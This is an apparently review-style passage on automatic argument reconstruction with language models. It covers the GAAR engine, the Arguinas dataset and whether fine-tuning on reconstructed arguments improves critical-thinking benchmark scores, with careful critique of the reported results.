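Researchers want a reconstruction to be both deductively valid and faithful to the text, so that it neither adds to the author's meaning nor distorts it. Betz and Richardson (2021) point out in *DeepA2* that these goals often conflict, which is one reason a text can have several legitimate reconstructions. For example, the argument "Jerry is a mouse, so he is afraid of cats" becomes valid if we add either "All mice are afraid of cats" or "If Jerry is a mouse, he is afraid of cats". The first premise explains why the conclusion follows,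 but the speaker may not believe that all mice are afraid of cats. The second attributes almost nothing new to the speaker, but it doesn't explain why being a mouse would make Jerry afraid.

### Earlier datasets and programs

Reconstructing arguments by hand is slow, so Betz and Richardson used a program that built valid arguments from logical templates and then wrote a text presenting each one, often leaving out premises, adding irrelevant sentences or disguising the logical form. They trained a small language model to recover the arguments from these texts, which make up the AAAC dataset. About 70% of its reconstructions of new texts on other subjects were valid. When it tried 16 different sequences of steps, at least one produced a valid reconstruction for virtually every text, though the texts were short and artificial.

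Trained annotators built the reconstructions in EntailmentBank, the dataset from *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021). They spent about 600 hours showing how known facts lead to the answers to 1,840 school science questions. In one step, light reflects off reflective objects and a mirror is a reflective object, so light reflects off a mirror. Each step had to be something that "a person would typically infer", a looser standard than deductive validity.

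AAR, an automatic argument reconstruction engine, is the direct predecessor of GAAR. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) built it in *ReviewScore* to find peer-review criticisms that rest on false premises. A language model writes a reconstruction, a logic program checks its validity, and the language model then judges its faithfulness. If either check fails, the model receives feedback and tries again, up to ten times. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, feedback raised the share of valid reconstructions from 89.5% to 100%, and human annotators' average faithfulness score rose from 2.91 to 4.47 out of 5.

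AAR could still lose part of an argument. One reviewer complained that a paper lacked insight on key questions and named two of them. AAR's final version kept only one of the two, presumably because lacking insight on either was enough to prove the conclusion.

### The six stages of GAAR

GAAR, which Ryu and colleagues published in 2026, extends this method to arguments of any kind. It works in six stages:

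1. A language model looks for fallacies. A formal fallacy is an error in an argument's logical form, while an informal one lies in its content, such as a misleading comparison.
2. The model rewrites the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, adding implicit premises where needed.
3. It translates each sentence into first-order logic, a formal language for stating that something has a property or that everything with one property has another. It also writes a key explaining the symbols.
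4. A program called a solver tests whether all the premises could be true while the conclusion is false. If they could, the reconstruction is invalid and goes back to stage 2. If not, the solver removes any premise that no proof of the conclusion needs.
5. The model uses the key to translate the formulas back into English, which shows what they actually mean.
6. The model judges whether the result is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If it fails on any of these, the engine returns to stage 2 with written feedback.

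In stage 4, the solver looks for all minimal sets of premises that each prove the conclusion, and keeps every premise that appears in at least one of these sets. If an author gives two independent reasons, the solver keeps both, which guards against the kind of loss in the peer review example.

GAAR skips stage 4 for arguments with formal fallacies and leaves them invalid, because making them valid would hide the error. In one argument from the dataset, the premises are that cultures would disagree widely about morality if there were no objective moral absolutes, and that cultures do disagree widely. The conclusion is that there are no such absolutes. This is the same error as arguing that if it had rained, the street would be wet, and the street is wet, so it rained.

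### One argument, two rounds

Ryu and colleagues illustrate GAAR with an argument for allowing abortion. Its author says that we allow contraception and that abortion is no different in effect, since both prevent a potential human being from developing, and that the comparison is even closer for the morning-after pill. GAAR detected a possible false equivalence. Because that is an informal fallacy, GAAR still tried to produce a valid reconstruction.

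The table shows both attempts translated into logic. Here ∀x means "for any x", ∧ means "and", C is contraception and A is abortion. "Prevents development" is short for "prevents the development of a potential human being".

| Statement | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | We allow contraception: L(C) | Same |
| Premise 2 | Contraception prevents development: P(C) | Same |
| Premise 3 | Abortion prevents development: P(A) | Same |
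| Premise 4 (implicit) | Anything that prevents development has the morally relevant property: ∀x [P(x) → M(x)] | If contraception and abortion both prevent development, they are relevantly similar: (P(C) ∧ P(A)) → R(C, A) |
| Premise 5 (implicit) | If any two things have this property and we allow one, we should allow the other: ∀x ∀y [(M(x) ∧ M(y) ∧ L(x)) → L(y)] | If the two are relevantly similar and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion: (R(C, A) ∧ L(C)) → S(A) |
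| Conclusion | We allow (or should allow) abortion: L(A) | We should allow abortion: S(A) |

The first version is valid. Premises 2, 3 and 4 imply that contraception and abortion both have the morally relevant property. We allow contraception, so premise 5 implies that we should allow abortion too.

But the model judged this version unfaithful because premises 4 and 5 covered far more than the author intended, including abstinence. They would imply that we should allow forced sterilisation, since it also prevents the development of potential human beings. An opponent could easily refute that rule without addressing the author's comparison. The model also objected that "we allow abortion" describes what people do, while the author was arguing about what they should do; the symbol L had covered both meanings.

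In the second round, the engine limited the implicit premises to contraception and abortion and added a separate symbol, S, for "we should allow". The new version is also valid, and the model accepted it as faithful.

The first draft had a sixth premise, that the morning-after pill is very similar to early abortion, which is missing from the final version. Its formula included only the claim that the pill has the morally relevant property and left out the similarity. The solver then removed the premise because no proof needed it. The final version doesn't mention the pill, yet the model judged it complete. The pill was probably a supporting example rather than an essential premise, but the solver can't detect a poor translation because it checks only the formulas.

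### How the engine makes other arguments valid

Many good arguments are not deductively valid as stated. An inductive argument generalises from observed cases, an analogical argument applies what is true of one thing to something similar, and an abductive argument infers the explanation that best fits the facts. GAAR's templates make them valid by adding a premise of the form "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". Here are some invented examples:

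| Type | Stated premises | Added premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | The last 50 buses were late. | If the last 50 buses were late, the next one will be late. | The next bus will be late. |
| Analogical | Toads are similar to frogs, and frogs need damp places. | If toads are similar to frogs and frogs need damp places, toads need damp places. | Toads need damp places. |
| Abductive | The street is wet, and overnight rain would explain this. | If the street is wet and overnight rain would explain this, it rained overnight. | It rained overnight. |

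The conclusions are no more certain than before. Someone who thinks a street cleaner may have wet the street can accept the stated premises and reject the added one.

The same method can make any argument valid, however bad it is. "Wind farms spoil the view, so the library should charge a fee" becomes valid if we add "If wind farms spoil the view, the library should charge a fee". *The Problem of Missing Premises* calls such a premise the "associated conditional" and argues that it is redundant, because anyone who can assess it could have assessed the original argument directly. If we add one to every argument, they all become valid and critics can only dispute their premises.

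Replacing the conditional with a general rule makes the reconstruction more informative, but may attribute to the author a claim that is much easier to attack than the original argument. GAAR's first attempt at the abortion argument had this problem. In the second version, premises 4 and 5 together amount to little more than the claim that we should allow abortion if the first three premises are true. Under the engine's instructions for judging faithfulness, the model should reject general rules that go beyond the author's intent. This makes the reconstruction fairer to the author, but the added premise can end up only restating the disputed step.

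*Deductivism as an interpretative strategy* argues that recasting an argument as deductive is justified only if the arguer is trying, or ought to be trying, to give a deductive argument. Someone who says that the next bus will probably be late is not trying to give one. In *A Hoard of Hidden Assumptions*, Miller describes a temptation to rescue invalid arguments by supposing that a premise is missing. His example is Hume's claim that all reasoning from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past.

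Finding a premise that completes an argument is weak evidence that the argument's author had it in mind, because language models can readily write premises that support a claim or contradict it. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) had DeepSeek v3.2 write premises that lead from a stated premise to a claim in one, two or three steps. The model also wrote premises meant to contradict the claim or leave it open. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) gives a program the relation between a premise and a claim, either support or contradiction, and has it generate an implicit premise to justify that relation.

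An added premise can make a weak step in an argument easier to see. One argument in Ryu and colleagues' dataset cites a doctor's opinion as a reason to reject mandatory vaccination. The reconstruction adds the premise that if the doctor says you cannot force people into medical procedures, society should reject mandatory vaccination. Stating this premise makes it clear that the argument infers a lot from one person's opinion.

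Ryu, Jang and colleagues note that the conditional premises added in their peer review reconstructions are often trivially true. One is that if a paper fails to provide insights on key questions, it lacks insights on key questions. A critic of such an argument has to look at the other premises. Checking premises separately seems to help. The four models they compared agreed more with human scores when arguments were scored premise by premise than when they were scored as a whole. For GPT-5, agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.35 on a version of kappa, although the human scores also differed between the two methods.

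### Validity and faithfulness in practice

Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR with Claude Sonnet 4.5, without its extended reasoning mode, and compared it with AAR and with models that reconstructed arguments from a single prompt. A model judge chose the more faithful of two reconstructions of the same argument or called a tie. The last column of the table shows how often each method beat GAAR, excluding ties.

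| Method | Valid | Won against GAAR on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GAAR | 100% | – |
| AAR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.8% | 26.4% |

GAAR's validity score is high largely because the engine sends invalid reconstructions back for another attempt. The score presumably also excludes arguments with formal fallacies, which the engine deliberately leaves invalid. The checks also differed. The checking model had to translate a prompted model's reconstruction exactly as written, while in GAAR's own check the model could add premises that the proof needed. The score shows that GAAR can reliably produce valid formulas, but its 19-point lead over GPT-5.2 may overstate its advantage.

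GAAR and GPT-5.2 were about equally faithful. The percentages in the validity column are consistent with a sample of 120 arguments, which would give GPT-5.2's 48.8% a margin of error of at least 9 points. Neither that result nor the one for Claude without reasoning is clearly different from an even split. This is still a good result for GAAR, which made the same model's reconstructions valid without clearly making them less faithful. The judge's instructions penalised premises that filled gaps the author had not addressed, which may have put GAAR at a disadvantage.

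The conflict between validity and faithfulness is clearer in smaller models. Ryu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on GAAR's reconstructions, and 95.0% of its own reconstructions were then valid, compared with 25.8% for Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size, used without reasoning. But Qwen3-8B's reconstructions were judged more faithful in 64.0% of the comparisons between the two models that had a winner.

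Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main judge and also ran the engine, so it might have favoured its own work. Human experts checked 209 of its translations into logic and found 99.0% correct. They also compared 120 pairs of reconstructions, and Claude's faithfulness judgements were 89.5% accurate. These results make GAAR's large lead over AAR more credible. But none of the pairs involved GPT-5.2, and that comparison was close enough that an error rate of about 10% could easily change the winner.

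Ryu and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. GPT-5.1 chose GAAR over AAR in 73% of decided comparisons and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 68%, compared with 79% for Claude. Every reconstruction compared was valid, so the results reflect only faithfulness.

For the prompted models, the check with other judges used a combined score in which a valid reconstruction automatically beats an invalid one. GPT-5.2 won 40.8% of decided comparisons with GPT-5.1 as the judge, 33.7% with Gemini and 33.3% with Claude. About 23 of its 120 reconstructions were invalid and lost automatically. If GPT-5.1 declared no ties, GPT-5.2 won about 49 of the other 97 comparisons, and any ties would make its share of the decided ones larger. So when both reconstructions were valid, GPT-5.1 chose GPT-5.2's in at least half of the decided comparisons. GPT-5.1 may have favoured a model from the same company, but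 its judgements do not show that GAAR is more faithful.

Much of GAAR's faithfulness seems to come from the judgement in stage 6. Without it, the engine won 25.3% of decided comparisons against the full version. Removing just one of the three criteria made little difference, with win rates of 45.9% to 48.6%. The special treatment of fallacies mattered most for arguments with formal fallacies, where the full engine won 73.6% of comparisons against a version without it.

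### The Arguinas dataset

Ryu and colleagues used GAAR to create Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 arguments with their reconstructions. They kept 241 for testing and fine-tuned models on the other 2,934, which raised most of the models' scores on the seven critical thinking tasks. The arguments come from two editions of a debating handbook, the debate website ProCon.org, a New York Times opinion series, an Anthropic dataset on persuasion, and GPT models. Language models wrote more than half of the arguments, and GPT-5.2 inserted fallacies into some of these.

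A reconstruction has 8.15 premises on average, and 41% of the premises are implicit. One of the shorter examples defends animal experiments. Its explicit premises are that the experiments have led to many medical breakthroughs, that nothing else could have produced these, and that animals share essential biology with humans. GAAR added two implicit premises:

- If all this is true, animal experimentation saves human lives.
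- If animal experimentation saves human lives, we should not ban all animal testing.

An opponent who accepts every medical claim can still reject the second implicit premise by arguing that saving human lives does not justify making animals suffer.

The New York Times pieces are longer on average than the ordinary GPT-written arguments (394 words against 331) but have fewer premises (8.1 against 9.5). Ryu and colleagues suggest that people use more rhetoric and that models argue more directly. It is also possible that Claude, which produced the reconstructions, finds premises more easily in text written by other models.

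Cost also affected the quality of the dataset. Ryu and colleagues tried 13 models and settings in the engine, and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting gave the most faithful reconstructions. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead because GPT-5.2 cost more than four times as much to run.

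## Does training on reconstructed arguments improve the scores?

Critical thinking teachers have students practise on many worked arguments, hoping they will reason better about other subjects. Researchers have tried the same with language models. Fine-tuning on reconstructed arguments teaches a model to write valid reconstructions, but that does not by itself show that the model gets better at comparing arguments, choosing warrants or answering exam questions.

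### An early attempt with GPT-2

In 2021, Betz and colleagues generated short texts that each present a deductively valid argument. In one, Susan is a friend of Chloe and no sister of Lisa is a friend of Chloe, so Susan is not a sister of Lisa. The texts covered 71 argument forms. The researchers trained three versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on these texts mixed with an equal number of extracts from news stories and books. The largest version had 762 million parameters, far fewer than the models in later experiments had.

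The models first had to finish the conclusions of new arguments. The table shows how often they gave the right ending and how often they gave its exact opposite, for example by leaving out a "not".

| Model and arguments | Right conclusion | Opposite conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without this training | 10.7% | 1.5% |
| Trained, familiar forms with new subjects and wording | 76.2% | 3.2% |
| Trained, new forms with new subjects and wording | 45.8% | 22.1% |

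The original GPT-2 rarely gave either the correct conclusion or its opposite, so part of the improvement comes from learning what kind of ending the task requires. On new argument forms, the trained models gave the correct conclusion about twice as often as its opposite, which is better than choosing at random whether to include the "not", but far from reliable.

The researchers then tried tests that did not resemble the training texts. Two tested natural language inference, with questions such as whether "The girl is eating food" follows from "The girl is eating a pizza". Training raised accuracy on the GLUE diagnostics by 5 to 17 percentage points. On SNLI, it raised the two smaller models' accuracy by up to 8 points but lowered the largest model's.

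The training did not improve scores on LogiQA's civil service questions or on choosing between two warrants, the task that later became ArgRC. The second result makes sense because the training texts state every premise and so give no practice in finding a missing one.

### The 2026 experiment

Ryu and colleagues trained models on Arguinas, their dataset of more realistic material. They then trained the base models on each critical thinking test's own training set, but tested the instruction-tuned models without further training.

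For the base models, they compared Arguinas with five alternatives:

- **No first stage:** the model trained only on the test's own training set (direct fine-tuning).
- **Argument texts:** the model first read the arguments in Arguinas without their reconstructions.
- **Free-form analyses:** it first learned to write ordinary prose analyses of the arguments, which a larger Qwen model had produced. They were about as long as the reconstructions.
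- **AAAC:** it first learned to reconstruct short synthetic arguments.
- **EntailmentBank:** it first learned to show how known facts lead to answers to school science questions.

The researchers kept the total number of training steps equal. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The scores are macro F1 for WebisArgQuality20, ArgsNovel and LegalArg, and accuracy for the other tests.

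| Test | No first stage | Argument texts | Free-form analyses | AAAC | EntailmentBank | Arguinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebisArgQuality20 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 34.8 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 41.0 |
| UKPConvArg2 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 91.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| WebisCMV20 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 56.0 |
| ArgsNovel | 52.0 | 49.9 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 49.1 | 52.5 |
| ArgRC | 86.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 90.8 |
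| LegalArg | 47.2 | 48.6 | 51.7 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| ReClor | 74.1 | 78.3 | 74.3 | 77.2 | 77.6 | 79.0 |

And these are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Test | No first stage | Argument texts | Free-form analyses | AAAC | EntailmentBank | Arguinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebisArgQuality20 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 33.4 | 37.7 | 39.0 | 37.8 |
| UKPConvArg2 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
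| WebisCMV20 | 53.3 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 50.2 | 56.7 |
| ArgsNovel | 53.1 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 49.9 | 46.0 | 53.4 |
| ArgRC | 91.7 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
| LegalArg | 54.7 | 57.9 | 56.4 | 61.6 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| ReClor | 84.5 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 84.7 | 84.1 | 85.4 |

With both models, Arguinas came first on six tests and second on WebisArgQuality20. Compared with direct fine-tuning, it raised the average score by 3.6 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger one. Nearly half of each increase came from LegalArg, which has only 98 items.

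For the 4B model, five of the seven gains over direct fine-tuning are statistically significant: 11.3 points on LegalArg, 4.9 on ReClor, 4.2 on ArgRC, 2.2 on WebisCMV20 and 1.6 on WebisArgQuality20. The gains of 0.4 on UKPConvArg2 and 0.5 on ArgsNovel could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not report significance tests for the 8B model, whose gains on ArgRC and ReClor are only four or five items each.

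The significance tests resample only the test items, so they do not measure how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs. That variation could be substantial. After the same direct fine-tuning, the 8B model scored 4.4 points lower than the 4B model on WebisArgQuality20, more than twice the size of the significant gain on that test.

Ryu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from a different family, and tested it on three of the tasks. Training on Arguinas raised its accuracy from 77.7% to 83.5% on UKPConvArg2 and from 59.1% to 61.6% on ReClor. On WebisArgQuality20, its score went from 33.4 to 34.2, which is about what random guessing would achieve. Training on AAAC produced a negligible gain of 0.02 points on ReClor and no gain on the other two tasks. The benefit of Arguinas is not limited to Qwen, but nobody knows whether Llama would have gained as much from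 the argument texts alone.

### Do the reconstructions explain the gains?

The significance tests compare Arguinas only with direct fine-tuning, so they show that some part of the first stage helped, not that reconstruction did. The other training conditions are more informative about the cause. For the 4B model, at least one alternative produced most of each significant gain:

| Test | Gain from Arguinas | Best alternative | Gain from that alternative |
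|---|---|---|---|
| WebisArgQuality20 | 1.6 | Argument texts | 1.7 |
| WebisCMV20 | 2.2 | Argument texts | 1.7 |
| ArgRC | 4.2 | Free-form analyses | 3.7 |
| LegalArg | 11.3 | AAAC | 8.8 |
| ReClor | 4.9 | Argument texts | 4.2 |

On ReClor, adding the reconstructions to the argument texts raised the score by only 0.7 points, or three to four questions out of 500. Most of the gain may therefore come from training on the argument texts, or just from extra training on English prose before the exam questions.

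This table overstates how well the alternatives did, because it shows the best of several for each test, which favors lucky results. No single alternative did well on every test, and training on the argument texts lowered the 8B model's average by 1.4 points. Arguinas was consistently at or near the top, which is the best evidence that it offers something the others lack.

LegalArg provides the clearest sign that reconstruction itself helps. With both models, training on any of the three step-by-step reconstruction datasets led to higher scores than training on either the argument texts or the free-form analyses. But AAAC's artificial arguments worked almost as well as Arguinas, so the benefit on this test does not seem to depend much on realistic arguments or careful treatment of implicit premises. It could come from learning to connect statements explicitly. The test set is small, so the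 exact order of the scores is unreliable.

Training on AAAC had little effect on warrant choice, raising the 4B model's ArgRC score by 0.8 points and lowering the 8B model's by 1.0. Betz and colleagues also failed to improve warrant choice with synthetic arguments in 2021.

The base models probably did not write out reconstructions during the test, because their final stage of training taught them to produce only the answer. Any benefit must therefore come from changes in how the models process the test items, which makes it harder to tell whether they learned anything like the method taught to students.

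### Starting from an instruction-tuned model

The second way of training shows whether reconstruction helps a model that can already follow instructions. The table gives scores before and after training on Arguinas.

| Test | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebisArgQuality20 | 34.7 | 36.4 | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| UKPConvArg2 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
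| WebisCMV20 | 52.5 | 53.4 | 50.6 | 52.6 |
| ArgsNovel | 49.3 | 53.6 | 49.7 | 47.5 |
| ArgRC | 71.7 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 74.3 |
| LegalArg | 65.4 | 61.8 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| ReClor | 81.3 | 81.1 | 69.4 | 73.1 |

Eleven of the 14 scores rose, mostly by a few points. The largest increase, 11.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B on WebisArgQuality20, only brought the model up to chance level. Random guessing would score about 33 on this test, and always choosing the same argument would score about 20. The model's original score of 22.4 suggests that it gave nearly the same answer every time before training.

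Ordinary instruction tuning improved LegalArg and ReClor scores more than the researchers' two stages of training combined. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 65.4 on LegalArg and 81.3 on ReClor without any extra training, while the 4B base model scored 58.5 and 79.0 after training on both Arguinas and each test's own training set. The LegalArg gain from the first way of training also started from a low baseline, since direct fine-tuning scored 47.2, no better than chance.

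Training on Arguinas lowered the instruction-tuned 4B model's LegalArg score by 3.7 points and barely changed its ReClor score. The LegalArg drop could be due to chance, since the test has only 98 items. Still, there is no sign that training on reconstructed arguments helped this fairly capable small model on the two tests where the base model had gained most.

The model had learned to reconstruct arguments, since 96.7% of its reconstructions were valid, the highest share among the four Qwen models that Ryu and colleagues trained on Arguinas. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest share, 88.3%, and the least faithful reconstructions, but its test scores improved more on average. It started from lower scores, which may explain its larger gains. Still, if learning to reconstruct arguments were the main cause of the gains, we would expect the models that learned it best to improve most.

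Leading models have almost no room to improve on ReClor, since they already answer nearly all LSAT questions of the same kind correctly. Nobody appears to have tested whether training on Arguinas helps a leading model on harder material.

### What helped and what hurt

Ryu and colleagues trained the 8B base model on different parts of Arguinas to find out which arguments were most useful. They kept the amount of data equal within each comparison and averaged the results on WebisCMV20, ArgRC, LegalArg and ReClor.

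Including fallacious arguments lowered the average score, although they made up only 9.2% of the training items. The researchers suggest this happened because the arguments in the tests are mostly free of fallacies. That explanation fits LegalArg poorly, since 73 of its 98 items propose a wrong answer, often with faulty reasoning. ReClor also has questions about finding flaws. Alternatively, the fallacies may have made the training signal less consistent, because the GAAR engine leaves formal fallacies invalid but makes other arguments valid.

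They therefore left the fallacies out of their main experiments. This may have given Arguinas a small unfair advantage, because they apparently based the choice on scores on the same test items they later used to compare Arguinas with AAAC and EntailmentBank. Using a separate set of items to make the choice would have avoided the problem.

Training on arguments written by people helped more than training on arguments written by language models, though an equal mixture did nearly as well as human arguments alone. Short arguments were better than those of 290 words or more, and arguments with fewer than seven premises were better than those with nine or more. Human arguments also tend to be shorter and have fewer premises. In the sources written entirely by people, they average about 190 words and 6.6 premises, compared with more than 330 words and nine premises for ordinary GPT-written ones.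 Human arguments may therefore have helped because they were shorter, not because people wrote them. Short training arguments also resemble the test arguments more closely, since only 10.8% of the test arguments are long.

Training on arguments with many implicit premises helped most on ArgRC, where the model has to choose a missing warrant, while training on arguments with few helped most on ReClor, where the passage states most of the premises. One would expect this if the model were learning particular skills and not just getting used to the subject matter.

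The comparison of reconstruction quality is better evidence that reconstruction matters than the comparison with AAAC, because it changes the reconstructions without also changing the kind of argument. The researchers replaced GAAR's final reconstructions with either its first drafts, written before any feedback on faithfulness, or reconstructions that a large Qwen model wrote from a single prompt. Both replacements produced smaller gains, but the researchers did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

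Training on Arguinas also reduced the amount of test-specific data the 8B model needed. After that training, the model needed only 10% of ReClor's training questions (about 460) to do about as well as a model fine-tuned directly on 25% to 50% of them. On WebisCMV20, it needed only a quarter of the training data to match direct fine-tuning on all of it, but direct fine-tuning scored only 53.3%, barely above the roughly 52% from always answering "delta".

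### Did the models see the test arguments in training?

Ryu and colleagues split WebisArgQuality20 at random, so almost every test argument also appears in the training set, though in different pairs. They also split UKPConvArg2 at random and do not mention keeping pairs that share an argument on the same side of the split.

The overlap in UKPConvArg2 must also be almost complete, because each argument appears in roughly 17 pairs. If one of an argument's pairs is in the test set, the chance that none of its other 16 pairs is in the training set is about 0.1¹⁶, which is effectively zero.

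This overlap matters more for UKPConvArg2 because it excludes inconsistent choices. A model that has memorized from training that A beats B and B beats C can infer that A beats C without evaluating either argument. It could also learn that A usually wins. WebisArgQuality20 has noisier labels, so memorizing past results would help less, and the low scores suggest it did not help much.

The overlap means that UKPConvArg2 scores above 92% may overstate how well the models would judge new arguments. A fairer test would hold out whole debates, as Heinisch and colleagues did for novelty by keeping training and test topics separate. The overlap does not explain why Arguinas did better than the alternatives, because all the training conditions used the same split.

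The paper also describes a random 90/10 split for WebisCMV20, but the actual proportions are closer to 78/22, so the researchers probably kept the split that Al-Khatib and colleagues published.

### Training on many argumentation tasks

Researchers can train a model on many argumentation tasks at once instead of teaching one skill and hoping that it carries over. For *ArgInstruct*, Stahl, Park and colleagues (2025) collected 105 tasks from 30 existing datasets and wrote instructions for each. The tasks include finding claims, rating arguments and writing counterarguments. The researchers held back 21 tasks from nine datasets to test whether a model could handle tasks it had not been trained on.

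Llama-3-70B generated about 52,000 further tasks, each with one example. When two of the researchers checked 200 of these, 87% had a valid instruction but only 62.5% had a fully correct answer. The table shows how different training mixtures affected the performance of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on the unseen tasks. For rating tasks, an error below 1 means the model did better than it would have by always predicting the average rating.

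| Model | F1 on classification tasks | Relative error on rating tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B with general instruction tuning | 50 | 2.1 |
| The same, plus invented tasks | 52 | 2.6 |
| The same, plus tasks from existing datasets | 63 | 2.1 |
| The same, plus both (ArgInstruct) | 65 | 1.9 |
| Google's own instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59 | 1.5 |

Nearly all of the gain in classification came from the existing datasets. ArgInstruct also scored only three points higher than Google's ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model, which these researchers had not trained in argumentation. Every model's error on the rating tasks was above 1, so none was useful for predicting quality scores.

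Training on the exact task still works better. Stahl and colleagues compared their model, ArgInstruct, with the best specialised system on six tasks, and the specialised system scored higher every time. The scores were close on three of the tasks. But ArgInstruct scored 47 against 84 on deciding how the parts of student essays relate to each other, a task it had not been trained on.

A second project shows even more clearly that training on one task can do little to improve performance on another. For *AMELIA*, Savingy and Yun (2025) converted 19 datasets into a common format covering eight tasks, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each task separately and on all of them together. The table shows F1 scores for five of the tasks, and its second column gives the range for models trained on one of the other tasks.

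| Task | Few-shot, no training | Trained on one other task | Trained on this task | Trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting claims | 67.8 | 48.9–74.9 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| Support, attack or neither | 36.0 | 26.9–38.6 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Classifying evidence | 49.3 | 33.9–46.8 | 75.2 | 73.8 |
| Identifying a fallacy | 48.5 | 35.1–48.0 | 82.9 | 82.5 |
| Rating argument quality | 31.8 | 20.4–41.9 | 69.5 | 69.8 |

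Training on a single other task seldom helped much. The pairings that helped most were plausible ones, such as training on evidence detection before looking for claims, or on fallacies before rating quality. Some of the apparent transfer comes from learning the answer format. On stance detection, which has two possible answers, the original model scored 14.1 without examples, far below random guessing. Training on any of the other tasks raised this to between 60.4 and 76.0.

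Savingy and Yun's joint model scored within 1.4 points of the specialised models on all of these tasks. They describe its results as a sign of effective transfer between tasks, but the results mainly show that one model can learn all eight with little loss of accuracy. They aren't evidence that practice in one kind of argument analysis improves another. The quality scores may also be too high, because they are based on Wachsmuth and colleagues' 320 arguments, and ratings of the same argument on different dimensions may be in both the training and test sets.

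They also merged the eight specialised models by combining the parameter changes from their training. This avoids training a joint model, but the best merged version scored only 72.5 on support and attack and 57.5 on quality.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the one reconstruction given for each argument in the training data, even though an argument can have several good ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes those that earn higher rewards more probable. Any good reconstruction can then earn a reward, if there is a reliable way to recognise one.

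The Argunauts project trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on reconstructed arguments. The first stage, described in *Argunauts Training Phase I* (2025), was ordinary training on a million examples. Half were general instructions, meant to preserve the model's other abilities, and the rest were synthetic reconstructions and argument maps, which show how claims support or attack each other. In a sample chat after this stage, the user asked for an argument's premises and conclusion, but the model only repeated an earlier map.

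*Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) adds the rewards. The model practises 14 tasks, and about 40 automatic checks test its answers, for example for correct formatting, deductive validity and unnecessary premises. Training makes answers that pass more probable than answers that fail. The model can also learn from its mistakes. For example, if it answers 65 to 8 × 7, the program can create a second exercise that asks it to mix up the digits of the product, for which 65 is the better answer. This teaches the model what was wrong with its original answer as well as that it was wrong.

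As the model improves, the amount of practice on each task changes so that the model trains mainly on tasks it has not mastered but whose prerequisites it has mastered. The model began to succeed at informal reconstruction after about four rounds of training and at reconstruction in formal logic after about 20. It never learned to produce a logical reconstruction that matched its own annotations of the text.

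These new skills did not carry over well to conversation. In one chat, the user gave a compressed version of the model a text arguing that school uniforms reduce crime, with figures from several schools. The model first replied that the text contained no clear argument. It later gave the conclusion that uniforms deter crime, but supported it with premises about bullying and belonging, leaving out all the crime figures. The article concludes that better analysis in the evaluations "does not translate directly into better performance in chats". It reports no results on outside benchmarks, so there is no evidence yet on whether this training improves critical thinking scores.

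Checkable rewards also don't ensure that a reconstruction is faithful to the original argument. Adding the premise "if the other premises are true, then the conclusion is true" can make any argument valid, and this premise passes a check for unnecessary premises because the proof needs it. The Argunauts project scores some other qualities, such as whether the premises fit the source text, but judging whether a reconstruction is fair to its author is much harder to automate.

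Problems with definite answers are easier to reward. *VeriLogic* (2026) gives separate rewards for the final answer and for proofs that a program verifies. The model tries to prove both a statement and its negation. Failing to prove either does not count as verified evidence that the answer is unknown, so the model cannot earn credit for "unknown" by writing bad proofs.

Combining the two approaches has produced uneven results on scientific argumentation. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on seven tasks based on research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals. Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the correct answers and wrote short explanations leading to them. The small models were trained first on these explanations, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, consistent reasoning and use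 of the source text.

The explanations helped most with recognising evidence. Reinforcement learning accounted for almost all of the 3B model's improvement at finding claims, but it made the 1B model worse at deciding whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. After both stages, the 3B model did better than OpenAI's o3 at classifying how authors respond to reviewers, where o3's accuracy was only 49.5%. But unlike o3, the 3B model had been trained on labelled examples, so part of its lead may come from learning how this dataset's annotators used the labels. o3 still did better at judging whether evidence supports a claim, where the labels depend less on convention, with an F1 of 86.5 against less than 80.

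## Can a model score well without following the argument?

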